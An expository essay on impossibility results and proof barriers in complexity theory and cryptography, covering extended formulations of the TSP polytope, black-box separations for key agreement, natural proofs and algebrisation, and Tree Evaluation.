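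$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The nonnegative rank of a matrix is the smallest $r$ for which it equals a product $TU$, where $T$ has $r$ columns, $U$ has $r$ rows and neither has a negative entry. Yannakakis proved that the size of the smallest extended formulation equals the nonnegative rank of the slack matrix.

To see why, write the polytope's inequalities as $Ax \le b$. If $S = TU$, the system $Ax + Ty = b$, $y \ge 0$ is an extended formulation with $r$ inequalities. Each corner satisfies it when $y is the matching column of $U$. A point outside the polytope has $A_i x > b_i$ for some $i$, and no entry of $Ty$ can be negative, so no $y$ satisfies the system. Conversely, if some extended formulation has $r$ inequalities, each original inequality is a combination of these $r$ with nonnegative coefficients. The coefficients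 form $T$, and the slacks of the corners in the $r$ inequalities form $U$.

The nonnegative rank for the square is 4. A product $TU$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, each a column of $T$ times a row of $U$. The non-zero entries of each piece form a rectangle, meaning the overlap of some rows with some columns. No entry is negative, so nothing can cancel, and the rectangles must avoid the zeros of $S$. Any two rows of $S$ both have a 1 in at most one column, so each rectangle covers at most two 1s. Covering all eight 1s takes at least four rectangles, so extra variables can't reduce the number of inequalities for a square below four.

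Fiorini, Massar and colleagues applied the same argument to a much larger matrix in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization* (2015), a result they first presented in 2012. The matrix has a row and a column for every string of $n$ zeros and ones. The entry for strings $a$ and $b$ is $(1-m)^2$, where $m$ is the number of positions in which both have a 1, so it is 0 exactly when $m = 1$. An earlier theorem implies that covering the nonzero entries with rectangles that avoid the zeros takes exponentially many rectangles.

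The matrix is part of the slack matrix of another polytope, which therefore has no extended formulation smaller than $2^{cn}$. Fiorini and colleagues encoded that polytope in tours of about $n^2$ cities. Every extended formulation of the TSP polytope, symmetric or not, therefore has size at least $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$, where $n$ is now the number of cities. Yannakakis was right that asymmetry couldn't yield a small program for tours, although he was wrong to doubt that it could help much in general.

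The group came to the travelling salesman problem from other work. Sebastian Pokutta, one of its members, told Lipton that he had been working on communication complexity, which studies how much information two parties must exchange to compute something together. He and his co-authors then noticed connections with Yannakakis's paper.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rothvoss (2013), in *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity*, proved that every extended formulation of the perfect matching polytope has size at least $2^{cn}$. By Yannakakis's reduction, the same holds for the travelling salesman polytope, which improves on the earlier bound of $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$. But matching, unlike the travelling salesman problem, is easy. In 1965, Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best perfect matching for any edge weights.

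Counting rectangles isn't enough to prove this bound. The slack for an odd group and a perfect matching is the number of matching edges that leave the group, minus one. Each pair of edges without a common node defines a rectangle, which consists of the odd groups that both edges leave and the matchings that contain both. These roughly $n^4$ rectangles cover every non-zero entry. However, an entry of $s$ lies in $s(s+1)/2$ of them, so adding up the rectangles makes the large entries too large. Rothvoss proved that every cover with few rectangles has a defect of this kind.

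An algorithm can get around the bound because it doesn't have to write out every inequality. Given a point outside the matching polytope, a computer can find in polynomial time an inequality that the point violates. That is enough for the ellipsoid algorithm, which only needs the inequalities one at a time. *The Exact Bipartite Matching Polytope Has Exponential Extension Complexity* (2022) gives a second example, perfect matchings with an odd number of red edges in graphs whose nodes form two sides, with edges only between the sides. The polytope of these matchings has no small extended formulation, but the matching problem has a polynomial-time algorithm even when the edges have weights.

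The bound for tours is therefore not evidence that the travelling salesman problem is hard, though people read it that way early on. In November 1992, Saltzman and others in the Usenet thread *NP Completeness Question* (Saltzman 1992) discussed Swart's new claim of a polynomial-size linear program for deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Vaughan Pratt argued that the proof must be wrong and cited Yannakakis's paper for an "exponential time lower bound". The paper bounds the size of symmetric linear programs, not the time a problem takes. Another contributor rightly objected that needing exponentially many constraints doesn't make a problem NP-hard.

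The 2012 result also prompted a claim that was too broad. Ronald de Wolf, a member of the group, said in *Decades-old P=NP 'proof' finally refuted* (2012), a news item from his Dutch institute, CWI, that linear programs are "altogether unable to solve the problem efficiently". The theorem covers only extended formulations of the TSP polytope. Yannakakis had shown that P equals NP exactly when one can efficiently construct polynomial-size linear programs for the weaker task of accepting every graph that has a tour and rejecting every graph that doesn't. Nobody has ruled out such a construction. Doing so would prove that P differs from NP, and there are barriers to many of the known methods for proving that.

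Diaby and Karwan (2016), in *On "Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization"*, argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their own linear programs for the travelling salesman problem, because these describe a tour with different variables. *Impossibility Refutations* (2019) makes a similar case against the earlier theorem. *Barriers to P=NP Proofs* warns against relying on such loopholes. If a small program encodes tours in unusual variables, one may be able to add variables and constraints that translate its solutions back into the variables $x_{ij}$. The result would be a small extended formulation of the TSP polytope, which can't exist. Falling outside the theorem is also no evidence that a program works, so referees still have to check it line by line, as they did with Swart's.

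## Key agreement from one-way functions

In the 1980s cryptographers kept failing to build secure key agreement from one-way functions. Unlike Yannakakis, they couldn't try to prove that no such construction exists, because most of them believed one was possible. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich instead proved that the usual method of construction was unlikely to work.

A one-way function $f$ is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given only $f(x)$ for a random $x$, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces $f(x)$. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output and whose outputs are as long as its inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would show that P differs from NP.

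In key agreement, two parties, Alice and Bob, start without a shared secret, exchange messages over a public line, and end up with the same key. An eavesdropper, Eve, hears every message but can't work out the key.

### Merkle's protocol

In autumn 1974 Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate taking a computer security course at Berkeley, wondered whether this was possible. As Merkle recalls in *The development of Public Key Cryptography*, he first thought it must be impossible and tried to prove it. The case where Alice uses no random numbers was easy, because Eve can run Alice's program herself on the messages she overhears and get Alice's key. But he couldn't extend the proof to the case where both parties use random numbers. In *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*, a collection of his drafts with a 1995 interview, Merkle (2002) says he began to doubt that it was impossible, and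 worked out a protocol within a few days. As with Lynch's mutual exclusion algorithm, the failed proof suggested what a construction would need, in this case randomness on both sides.

Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary (2009), in *Merkle Puzzles are Optimal*, describe a symmetric version of the protocol, in which everyone can compute a one-way function $H$:

1. Alice picks $10n$ random numbers from a range of $n^2$ and sends Bob the value of $H$ for each.
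2. Bob does the same with $10n$ numbers of his own.
3. They look for a value that appears in both lists. There are $100n^2$ pairs, and each matches with probability $1/n^2$, so they almost certainly find one. The number behind the matching value is their key.

Eve can see which value matched, but not which number produced it. If $H$ behaves like a random function, she can only try numbers from the range, which takes about $n^2/2$ attempts on average. Ignoring constant factors, Alice and Bob do $n$ units of work and Eve does $n^2$.

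In his course proposal, *Establishing secure communications between seperate secure sites over insecure communication lines*, Merkle labelled the method "Guessing" and added "No, I am not joking". His instructor told him to work on data compression instead, and he dropped the course. In 1975 a referee advised *Communications of the ACM* to reject his paper because it was outside the mainstream of cryptography. Whitfield Diffie remembers that he too was "convinced you couldn't do it" and persuaded a friend of Merkle's of this. None of them had an impossibility proof, and Diffie then went back to the problem and later found a much stronger protocol with Martin Hellman.

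Merkle's *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, which the journal published in 1978, describes a version that needs less memory. Alice sends $n$ puzzles, each of which takes about $n$ steps to solve. Bob solves one at random, tells Alice its label, and uses the key inside as their shared key. Eve doesn't know which puzzle has that label, so she has to solve puzzles until she finds it, and her work again grows as the square of theirs.

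Diffie and Hellman's protocol, and the later one by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, promised much more security. Cryptographers conjecture that breaking them takes more than polynomial time. But these protocols depend on particular algebraic problems, and an attacker might find a way to exploit the algebra. An arbitrary one-way function would be a safer foundation. Cryptographers could already build private-key encryption from any one-way function, and digital signatures and coin tossing over the telephone from any one-way permutation. But Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990) write in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* that "unsuccessful attempts" to get key agreement from one-way permutations alone had frustrated researchers.

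### Why an outright impossibility proof was unavailable

These researchers wanted to prove the statement "if one-way functions exist, then secure key agreement is possible". It is false only if one-way functions exist and secure key agreement is impossible. In *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives*, Reingold, Trevisan and Vadhan (2004) point out that cryptographers commonly believe both parts of the statement, which makes it trivially true. If key agreement is possible, one can "construct" it from a one-way function by ignoring the function and using a protocol that works without it. Refuting the statement would require proving that key agreement is impossible, and therefore that Diffie and Hellman's protocol is insecure.

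Impagliazzo and Rudich therefore looked at how cryptographers usually prove such statements. Nearly all known constructions were black-box, meaning that they used the one-way function only through its inputs and outputs, never its code. The security proofs usually treated the attacker the same way, giving a procedure that could invert the function by using any successful attacker as a subroutine, without looking at how the attacker worked. Reingold and colleagues call a construction with such a proof fully black-box. A proof that this method can't produce key agreement would be a barrier, and would be consistent with the common belief that key agreement is possible.

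### Breaking every protocol that relies on a random function

Impagliazzo and Rudich replaced the one-way function with a random oracle, a function with randomly chosen outputs that anyone can use, but only by querying it. The oracle is one-way without any unproved assumption, because its outputs follow no pattern. The only way to invert it is to try inputs, and no efficient algorithm can try more than a tiny fraction of them. A black-box construction must work with any one-way function, including this one. So if Eve can break every key-agreement protocol that relies on the oracle, there is no black-box construction of key agreement from one-way functions.

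Suppose first that there is no oracle and that Eve has unlimited computing power. She listens to the conversation, picks a random run of Alice's program that fits it, and outputs the key from that run. Bob knows nothing about Alice except what she said, so to him the run Eve picked is just as likely as the real one. Eve's key therefore matches Bob's exactly as often as Alice's does.

With an oracle, Alice and Bob can share information that isn't in the conversation, because both may have queried the same input. This is how Merkle's protocol works. Impagliazzo and Rudich call these shared inputs intersection queries and show that Eve can list them. To see why that is enough, suppose that Alice and Bob each end by querying the oracle on the finished key. The key is then an intersection query, so it must be on Eve's list.

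Their attack applies to protocols in which each party makes one query before each message. Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary describe it roughly as follows:

1. After Alice sends a message, Eve picks a random run of Alice's program that fits the conversation and the oracle answers Eve already has. If the run needs other answers, she makes them up.
2. She submits every query in this run to the real oracle and records the true answers.
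3. She repeats this about $1000n \log n$ times before Bob makes his next query. After Bob's message, she does the same with his program.

Suppose Bob is about to make a query, and the probability that Alice has already made it is at least $1/(10n)$. Each run that Eve samples then contains this query with about the same probability, so after $1000n \log n$ runs she has almost certainly asked it herself. If the probability is lower, Eve may miss the query, but the chance that it is an intersection query is less than $1/(10n)$. Over $n$ rounds these chances add up to at most about one in ten.

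This reasoning assumes that Bob knows no more about Alice than Eve does, which isn't quite true. Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary give a simple example. Alice picks either a string of zeros or a string of ones, queries it, and sends Bob the answer. Bob queries the string of ones. If his answer differs from hers, he knows that she picked the zeros, even though they have no query in common. Eve can't tell which string Alice picked until she makes a query of her own.

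The original proof deals with this by a counting argument. When what Alice and Bob know about each other makes Eve's samples seriously misleading, each new sample is likely to reveal a real query that she had missed. There are at most $n$ such queries, so if she takes many more than $n$ samples, most of them must be good enough for the simple argument. Impagliazzo and Rudich also failed repeatedly before they found the proof. They thank two colleagues for encouragement during "the many times we found a fatal flaw" in a supposed proof.

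### What assuming P = NP contributes

Eve needs only a polynomial number of queries, but she may need enormous computing time to find runs that fit the conversation. Checking whether a given run fits is quick, so if P equals NP, finding one is also quick, and so is choosing one at random. In that case, an efficient Eve can break every key agreement protocol in a world with a random oracle.

Impagliazzo and Rudich couldn't drop the assumption that P equals NP. If Diffie and Hellman's protocol is secure, Alice and Bob can use it and ignore the random oracle, and an efficient Eve will fail. The assumption removes every source of security except the oracle. By the theorem, anyone who proves a key agreement protocol secure with a random oracle also proves that P differs from NP, which few cryptographers expect to do while designing a protocol.

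Fully black-box constructions are impossible whether or not P = NP. Their security proofs have to turn every successful attacker, even one with unlimited computing time, into a way of inverting the function. Eve is such an attacker, and she makes only polynomially many queries. The proof would therefore give a way to invert a random function with polynomially many queries, which can't exist.

The theorem applies to one-way permutations as well as functions, because an algorithm that makes $q$ queries can tell a random function from a random permutation only if it sees the function give the same output for two different inputs. For $n$-bit strings, the probability of this is below $q^2/2^n$. The same limits apply to several other goals, including trapdoor functions, which are one-way functions that a secret makes easy to invert. Trapdoor functions are enough for key agreement, so a black-box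 construction of trapdoor functions would also give a black-box construction of key agreement. Impagliazzo and Rudich also describe an oracle with which one-way permutations exist but secure key agreement doesn't, so no argument that works with every oracle can prove that one-way permutations imply secure key agreement. P versus NP has the same kind of barrier.

### Between $n^2$ and $n^6$

Each of the $n$ rounds requires about $n \log n$ samples with up to $n$ queries each, so Eve makes about $n^3 \log n$ queries in all. This count applies to protocols that make one query before each message. Rewriting another protocol in this form may square its length, which raises the total to about $n^6 \log n$. Merkle's protocol resists any attack that makes far fewer than $n^2$ queries. For two decades, it therefore remained possible that a better protocol would take more than $n^2$ queries to break,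 up to roughly $n^6$. Merkle had asked whether his protocol was the best possible, and Impagliazzo and Rudich left the question open.

The answer could have mattered in practice. Suppose everyone's computer makes a billion queries per second, and Alice and Bob can each make $n = 10^9$ queries, which takes one second. If Eve needed $n^6 = 10^{54}$ queries, her computer would take about $3 \times 10^{37}$ years, and the protocol would be secure for any practical purpose. If she needs only $n^2 = 10^{18}$, the attack takes about 32 years, or less than two weeks on a thousand computers.

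Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary proved that about $n^2$ queries are always enough. Their Eve asks only "heavy" queries, rather than every query from the runs she samples. A query is heavy if Alice or Bob has made it with probability at least $\varepsilon/n$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Eve calculates this probability from what she knows, assuming she hasn't missed an intersection query so far.

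A short calculation shows why this saves so many queries. Alice and Bob make at most $2n$ queries between them. Even allowing for the chance that Eve has already missed something, each of her queries is one of theirs with probability at least $\varepsilon/2n$. The expected number of queries she makes is therefore at most

$$\frac{2n}{\varepsilon/2n} = \frac{4n^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The harder part is to show that Eve finds the intersection queries. Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary consider all the runs of Alice's and Bob's programs that fit what Eve knows, and show that each run of one is compatible with almost every run of the other. What Bob knows about Alice can therefore raise his chance of hitting one of her unseen queries only slightly above the threshold Eve uses. To come within ten percentage points of Alice's own rate of agreement with Bob, Eve may need up to $(160n)^2$ queries, or about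 $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ in the example above. The constant is large, but the bound grows at the same rate as Merkle's, so no protocol that relies only on a random function can improve on his by more than a constant factor.

An earlier version of the paper, posted in 2008, claimed the same theorem with a flawed proof. The proof used a setting in which Alice and Bob could get different answers to the same query, and wrongly assumed that their computations were then independent given what Eve knew. The authors later proved the theorem in a quite different way, but could no longer extend it to random permutations, where their bound is $n^4$. Impagliazzo had warned them that anyone attempting an $n^2$ bound would be tempted to believe, and even to think they had proved, intermediate results that are false. They admit that he was more prescient than they had realised.

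### Constructions that use the code

A cryptographer can still try to get around the separation with a construction that isn't black-box. One example, for a different task, is an identification scheme by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir that works with any one-way function $f$. Each user picks a secret $x$ and publishes $f(x)$ as an identity. She identifies herself with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other party that she knows $x$ without revealing anything else. The general method for such proofs needs $f$ written out as a circuit. A random oracle has no circuit, and no such proof is possible with one. This scheme was the only non-black-box construction of comparable generality that Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of, so they claimed only that most of the standard techniques would fail for key agreement.

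Reingold and colleagues consider constructions that treat the function as a black box but whose security proofs may use the attacker's code. They prove that if the existence of one-way functions implies key agreement at all, then such a construction exists, apart from a technicality about input lengths. This doesn't help anyone find a protocol. If key agreement is possible, for instance, the construction just ignores the function, as before. But it means that a researcher may be able to avoid the barrier by using the attacker's code instead of the function's. Reingold and colleagues cite work by Boaz Barak as a recent example of proofs that use the attacker's code.

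Identity-based encryption is the clearest case of a construction that got around a black-box separation. In it, a sender needs only the recipient's name or email address and a single public key for the whole system. A central authority gives each user a matching secret key. Earlier work had ruled out black-box constructions of such a system from the ordinary groups used in Diffie and Hellman's protocol. In 2017 Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg built such a system based on the hardness of the Diffie–Hellman problem in those groups.

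They put the users' individual public keys at the leaves of an enormous tree, which the authority computes only as needed. Each node has a short hash of the two nodes below it, so the hash at the root can serve as the public key for everyone. The sender doesn't know the hashes on the way down to the recipient, so she sends a chain of garbled circuits, scrambled programs that the recipient can run on one input each without learning anything but the output. Each circuit takes the hash at one level and encrypts what the recipient needs to run the next. To do this, it has to contain the full code of the encryption algorithm, which a black-box construction can't include. Brakerski, Lombardi and colleagues later extended the approach in *Anonymous IBE, Leakage Resilience and Circular Security from New Assumptions* to messages that also hide who the recipient is.

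Nobody in these sources has done the same for key agreement from one-way functions alone. The separation also leaves open whether one-way functions might help in combination with something else, since two ingredients can each be insufficient for a goal and still achieve it together. Couteau, Farshim and Mahmoody, in *Black-Box Uselessness*, call an ingredient black-box useless for a goal if, whenever a black-box construction achieves the goal from that ingredient and another ingredient $Z$, some black-box construction achieves it from $Z$ alone.

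They conjecture that one-way functions are useless for key agreement in this sense, and prove it for some restricted cases. These include single-round protocols, such as the symmetric version of Merkle's protocol, and protocols in which Alice and Bob always end up with the same key and one of them calls the one-way function only a constant number of times.

In the proof for the second case, Eve breaks the protocol if she can still sample runs efficiently when it also uses $Z$. If she can't, the sampling problem is hard to invert, so $Z$ already provides a one-way function, which can replace the original one. But Eve has to sample repeatedly, and each step may square the number of queries to $Z$, from $n$ to $n^2$ and then to $n^4$. The total stays polynomial only if the number of steps is constant, so the proof doesn't cover protocols in which both parties call the function many times.

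Even if the conjecture is true, it only concerns black-box constructions. Couteau and colleagues give an example of what it would leave possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. Impagliazzo and Rudich's argument also shows that no black-box construction can produce key agreement from one-way functions combined with this kind of obfuscation. Yet Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used these two tools to construct public-key encryption, which is enough for key agreement. Their construction is not black-box, because it obfuscates a program that contains the one-way function's code.

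## Circuit lower bounds and the Tree Evaluation problem

Complexity theorists trying to prove that P differs from NP have repeatedly failed to construct an impossibility proof. They can suspect their methods and try to prove a barrier, as Impagliazzo and Rudich did for black-box key agreement, or suspect the statement and look for the algorithm that it rules out. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP, so they have blamed the methods. But for Tree Evaluation, a problem that seemed to need a lot of memory, researchers looked for an algorithm and found one that needs surprisingly little.

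### Relativisation

An obvious method to try on P versus NP was diagonalisation, which Turing had used for the halting problem. One builds a program that simulates every program in some class and gives a different answer from each on at least one input, so no program in the class can solve the same problem. This shows, for example, that computers can solve more problems in $n^3$ steps than in $n^2$. Such a proof still works if all programs can query an oracle, because the simulating program can pass the queries on. A proof that still works with any oracle is said to relativise.

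*Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) shows that a proof cannot settle P versus NP if it still works when every program is given the same oracle, because P equals NP with one oracle and differs from NP with another. The first oracle can be one that solves a problem complete for polynomial space, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem computers can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With this oracle, programs can solve all those problems in polynomial time. NP contains no other problems, even with the oracle, since a computer can try all candidate solutions one after another without using much memory.

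The second oracle accepts at most one string of each length, and the problem is to tell whether it accepts any string of length $n$. If it does, one query with the right string confirms it, so the problem is in NP. To defeat a given polynomial-time program, we pick a large $n$ and answer "no" to all its queries about strings of that length. If the program outputs "no", we make the oracle accept a string of that length that the program didn't query. Such a string exists because the program has time to query only a tiny fraction of the $2^n$ strings. If the program outputs "yes", we make the oracle reject every string of that length. Doing this for every program in turn gives an oracle with which P differs from NP.

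Razborov and Rudich (1999) recall in *Natural Proofs* that diagonalisation and simulation were the only tools available in 1975. Oracle constructions explained why these tools had failed, and researchers turned to circuits.

### What the successful lower bounds had in common

A Boolean circuit computes a function of $n$ bits with a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Every polynomial-time algorithm has equivalent circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length, so if some problem in NP has no such circuits, P differs from NP. Nearly all functions need exponentially many gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But this counting argument doesn't identify a hard function in NP, and nobody has proved a lower bound above a small multiple of $n$ for any function in NP.

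In the 1980s researchers had more success with restricted circuits. They proved, for instance, that no polynomial-size circuit of constant depth computes parity, which is 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Researchers hoped to extend such methods to general circuits, but nobody managed it. Razborov and Rudich, who first presented their paper in 1994, thought it "hardly satisfactory" to explain this failure by saying that very bright people had tried and failed. Like Lagrange with the cubic and quartic, they looked for what the successful proofs had in common.

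Each proof used some property of Boolean functions. It showed that no function with the property has small circuits, then that the function of interest has the property. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if the property, or some narrower version of it, meets three conditions:

- Usefulness: no function with the property has polynomial-size circuits of the kind in question.
- Constructivity: given the table of all $2^n$ values of a function, a computer can check for the property in time polynomial in $2^n$.
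- Largeness: a random function has the property with probability at least $2^{-cn}$ for some constant $c$. This is small, but not negligible compared with the length of the table.

In the parity proofs, a function has the property if it never becomes constant when one fixes all but a certain number of its variables. Parity has it because flipping any free variable changes the result. Small circuits of constant depth lack it because some choice of fixed values makes them constant. A random function almost certainly has it. One can check for the property by trying every way to fix the variables. With 20 variables, the truth table has about a million entries, and there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, ways to set each variable to 0, 1 or free, which is less than the square of the table's length.

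Other proofs took more work to classify. Roman Smolensky had shown that constant-depth circuits can't compute parity even with extra gates that count modulo 3. He proved that low-degree polynomials approximate every function such circuits compute but do not approximate parity. Nobody knew an efficient test for the obvious property, having no such approximation, so it might not be constructive. Razborov and Rudich found a narrower property in the proof that a computer can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. They couldn't show that enough functions have this property, so they relaxed it until at least half of all functions had it, and the lower bound still followed.

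### Why a natural proof would break pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a random string. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had shown how to build functions from a generator that turns $k$ bits into $2k$. Their construction puts the seed at the root of a binary tree and applies the generator to it. The left child gets the first half of the output and the right child gets the second half, and the same step is repeated at each new node for $n$ levels. The function's value on an $n$-bit input is the first bit of the string at the leaf reached by following the input's bits down the tree.

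Each value takes only $n$ applications of the generator, so these functions have small circuits. Razborov and Rudich show that a natural proof against general circuits would distinguish them from random functions:

1. By usefulness, none of the functions built from seeds has the property.
2. By largeness, a random function has it with probability at least $2^{-cn}$.
3. By constructivity, a computer can check which is the case in time $2^{O(n)}$, that is, at most $2^{an}$ for some constant $a$.

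We can turn this test into an attack on the generator by replacing the generator's outputs in the tree with random strings, one node at a time. Going from a pseudorandom function to a random one takes about $2^n$ replacements, so at least one of them must change the test's result with probability at least $2^{-O(n)}$. At that node, the test distinguishes the generator's output from a random string. Since $n$ can be as small as $k^\varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the attack takes only about $2^{O(k^\varepsilon)}$ steps.

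Cryptographers conjecture that some generators resist attacks of this size. If they are right, natural proofs can't show that any problem in NP lacks polynomial-size circuits. The barrier is therefore conditional, unlike relativisation. However, Razborov and Rudich proved an unconditional result for the discrete logarithm, the problem of recovering $x$ from the remainder of $g^x$ on division by a prime. If this problem is hard enough, it yields a strong pseudorandom generator. A natural proof that it needs exponential-size circuits would both prove the generator secure and provide a way to break it, so no such proof exists.

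Razborov and Rudich also proved, without any assumption, that arguments of the kind used for parity can't establish the later bounds for constant-depth circuits with parity gates. Those bounds had required a stronger method, so their classification of proofs explained that earlier change of technique as well as the current failures.

### How much the barrier rules out

Whether the barrier matters depends on how hard its conditions are to avoid. Razborov and Rudich proved that largeness is hard to avoid when using a common method for bounding formula size. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output is used only once. The method assigns a number $\mu(f)$ to every function $f$. This number is at most 1 for single variables and their negations, and $\mu$ of an AND or OR is at most the sum of $\mu$ for its two parts. They showed that if $\mu(f) = t$ for even one function, then at least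 a quarter of all functions have $\mu$ at least $t/4$.

The proof takes a random function $g$ and writes

$$f = (g \wedge (\neg g \oplus f)) \vee (\neg g \wedge (g \oplus f)),$$

where $\oplus$ is 1 when its two sides differ. Each of the four parts is a random function when considered by itself. If more than three quarters of all functions had $\mu$ below $t/4$, some choice of $g$ would put all four parts below $t/4$, and $\mu(f)$ would be less than $t$. So a measure of this kind can't single out one hard function.

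They had no such theorem for constructivity, only the observation that known proofs satisfied it. Lower bounds for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, fall outside the scheme because nobody had a workable definition of a random monotone function. The barrier also doesn't apply to diagonalisation. *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) shows that if the threshold for largeness is lowered slightly, the argument against natural proofs no longer holds, and useful properties that meet the weaker condition provably exist.

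Razborov and Rudich wrote that researchers shouldn't give up on lower bounds, and that pessimism would be warranted only if a long time passed without a lower-bound proof that avoids the natural proofs barrier. Such proofs appeared within a few years. For example, *Algebrization* cites a theorem that some problems in PP, a large complexity class, don't have linear-size circuits, and its proof avoids both the relativisation and natural proofs barriers.

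### Algebrisation and Williams's theorem

Much of this progress came from arithmetisation, which turns logical formulas into polynomials. For example, $x$ AND $y$ becomes $xy$, and NOT $x$ becomes $1-x$. The polynomials agree with the formulas when the variables are 0 or 1, but one can also evaluate them at other numbers, which gives extra ways to check a computation. The method led to theorems that don't relativise, but it didn't settle P versus NP.

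In 2008 Aaronson and Wigderson explained this failure with a third barrier, algebrisation. In their version of the oracle test, the simulating machine may query both the oracle and a low-degree extension of it, a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on 0s and 1s and is also defined on other inputs. Many results based on arithmetisation survive this test even though they fail the original one, but no proof that survives it can settle P versus NP.

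In 2010 Ryan Williams proved a lower bound that avoids all three barriers. It concerns ACC⁰, the polynomial-size circuits of constant depth whose gates may also count modulo a fixed number, and NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions computers can check in exponential time. He proved that some problem in NEXP has no ACC⁰ circuits. The proof starts from an algorithm that determines whether any input makes an ACC⁰ circuit output 1, and does so somewhat faster than trying all $2^n$ inputs. It then goes roughly as follows:

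1. Suppose that every problem in NEXP has ACC⁰ circuits. Then small circuits can also describe the exponentially long solutions to these problems.
2. To solve such a problem, guess the circuit that describes a solution. Checking the guess amounts to asking whether some other ACC⁰ circuit ever outputs 1, and the algorithm answers this faster than brute force.
3. This would speed up every problem of this kind, which contradicts a theorem proved by diagonalisation: with guessing allowed, some problems that take $2^n$ steps can't be solved noticeably faster.

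The algorithm relies on the internal structure of ACC⁰ circuits, so the proof doesn't relativise or algebrise. The proof avoids largeness because diagonalisation concerns a specially constructed problem and doesn't supply a property that many random functions share. Constructivity is harder to avoid because, by a later theorem, a lower bound for NEXP holds exactly when some polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish at least one function from all those with circuits of the given type. It is less clear whether ACC⁰ really tested the natural proofs barrier, which applies only if such weak circuits can compute pseudorandom functions. The result is also far from resolving P versus NP, since NEXP is much larger than NP and ACC⁰ circuits are much weaker than general ones. Still, the barriers were a fairly good guide to what a successful proof would have to do differently.

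### Tree Evaluation

Another open question is whether every problem in P is also in L, the class of problems that computers can solve with logarithmic memory. The program can read the input but not write on it, so the input doesn't count towards the memory. For an input of a billion bits, logarithmic memory is a small multiple of 30 bits, enough to remember a few positions in the input. To show that P is larger than L, one must prove that some problem in P requires more than logarithmic memory.

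Cook, McKenzie and colleagues proposed Tree Evaluation as a candidate in *Pebbles and Branching Programs for Tree Evaluation*. In the simplest version of the problem, the input is a binary tree of height $h$. Each leaf has a value from 1 to $k$, and each inner node has a $k \times k$ table that gives the node's value for each pair of child values. The task is to find the root's value, which takes polynomial time when working up from the leaves.

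A pebble game models the memory this needs. A pebble on a node means that the program is storing that node's value. A leaf can receive a pebble at any time, but an inner node can receive one only while both its children have pebbles. After finding the value of the root's left child, the program has to keep that pebble in place while it evaluates the right subtree, and the same thing happens at each level below. It therefore needs about $h$ pebbles of $\log k$ bits each, or $h \log k$ bits in total (logarithms are base 2). The input has length about $2^h$ times a power of $k$, so logarithmic memory would be only about $h + \log k$ bits. If $h$ and $\log k$ are both about $\log n$, the program needs about $\log^2 n$ bits, while logarithmic memory would be about $\log n$ bits.

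Cook and colleagues conjectured that the larger amount is necessary, and proofs for restricted programs supported them. *Tree Evaluation Is in Space O(log n · log log n)*, by Cook and Mertz, lists several of these proofs. Some cover "thrifty" programs, which read only the table entries that match the true values of a node's children. Others cover programs that read each part of the input at most once. But these proofs left open whether the memory that holds one child's value could also help to compute the other's.

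### Computing in memory that is already full

Barrington's theorem had already shown that some computations can be done with much less memory than they seem to need. A branching program of width five reads one input bit at a time and stores only which of five states it is in, apart from its place in the program. In 1983 Allan Borodin and colleagues conjectured that branching programs of constant width need more than polynomial length to compute whether most of the input bits are 1. Three years later David Barrington disproved this by showing that width five and polynomial length are enough for every function with formulas of logarithmic depth, including this one.

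Barrington's programs shuffle five states. To compute $x$ AND $y$, a program applies a shuffle $\sigma$ if $x$ is 1 and a shuffle $\tau$ if $y$ is 1, then undoes $\sigma$ if $x$ is 1 and undoes $\tau$ if $y$ is 1. The shuffles cancel if either bit is 0, but if both are 1 and $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are suitably chosen, the states end up in a different order. The program never stores $x$ or $y$, and it can use the resulting shuffle as a step in computing a larger formula.

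In 2014 Harry Buhrman, Richard Cleve and others built on this work to challenge the assumption behind Tree Evaluation. They introduced catalytic computing, in which a program has a small amount of free memory and a large amount already full of someone else's data. The program may change this data but must restore it at the end. They proved that the full memory can help with some problems, unless several widely disbelieved statements are true.

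Multiplication shows how full memory can be useful. Suppose two registers hold unknown numbers $a$ and $b$, and a program can add $x$ to the first and $y$ to the second, then subtract them again. It can obtain the product $xy$ from

$$(a+x)(b+y) - (a+x)b - a(b+y) + ab = xy.$$

The program adds these four terms to an output register, changing the first two registers between additions. If $a=5$, $b=7$ and $x=y=1$, the terms add up to $48-42-40+35=1$. At the end, the output register has increased by 1 and the first two registers again contain 5 and 7, without the program having had to clear any memory.

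In Tree Evaluation, each bit of a node's value is a polynomial in the roughly $2\log k$ bits of its children's values. Extending the four-term formula to a product of $d$ factors takes $2^d$ terms, which is too many. In 2020 James Cook and Ian Mertz still managed to reduce the space by a factor of about $\log\log n$ from the $\log^2 n$ bits that the pebbling method uses. The improvement was small, but it refuted the claim that $h \log k$ bits are necessary.

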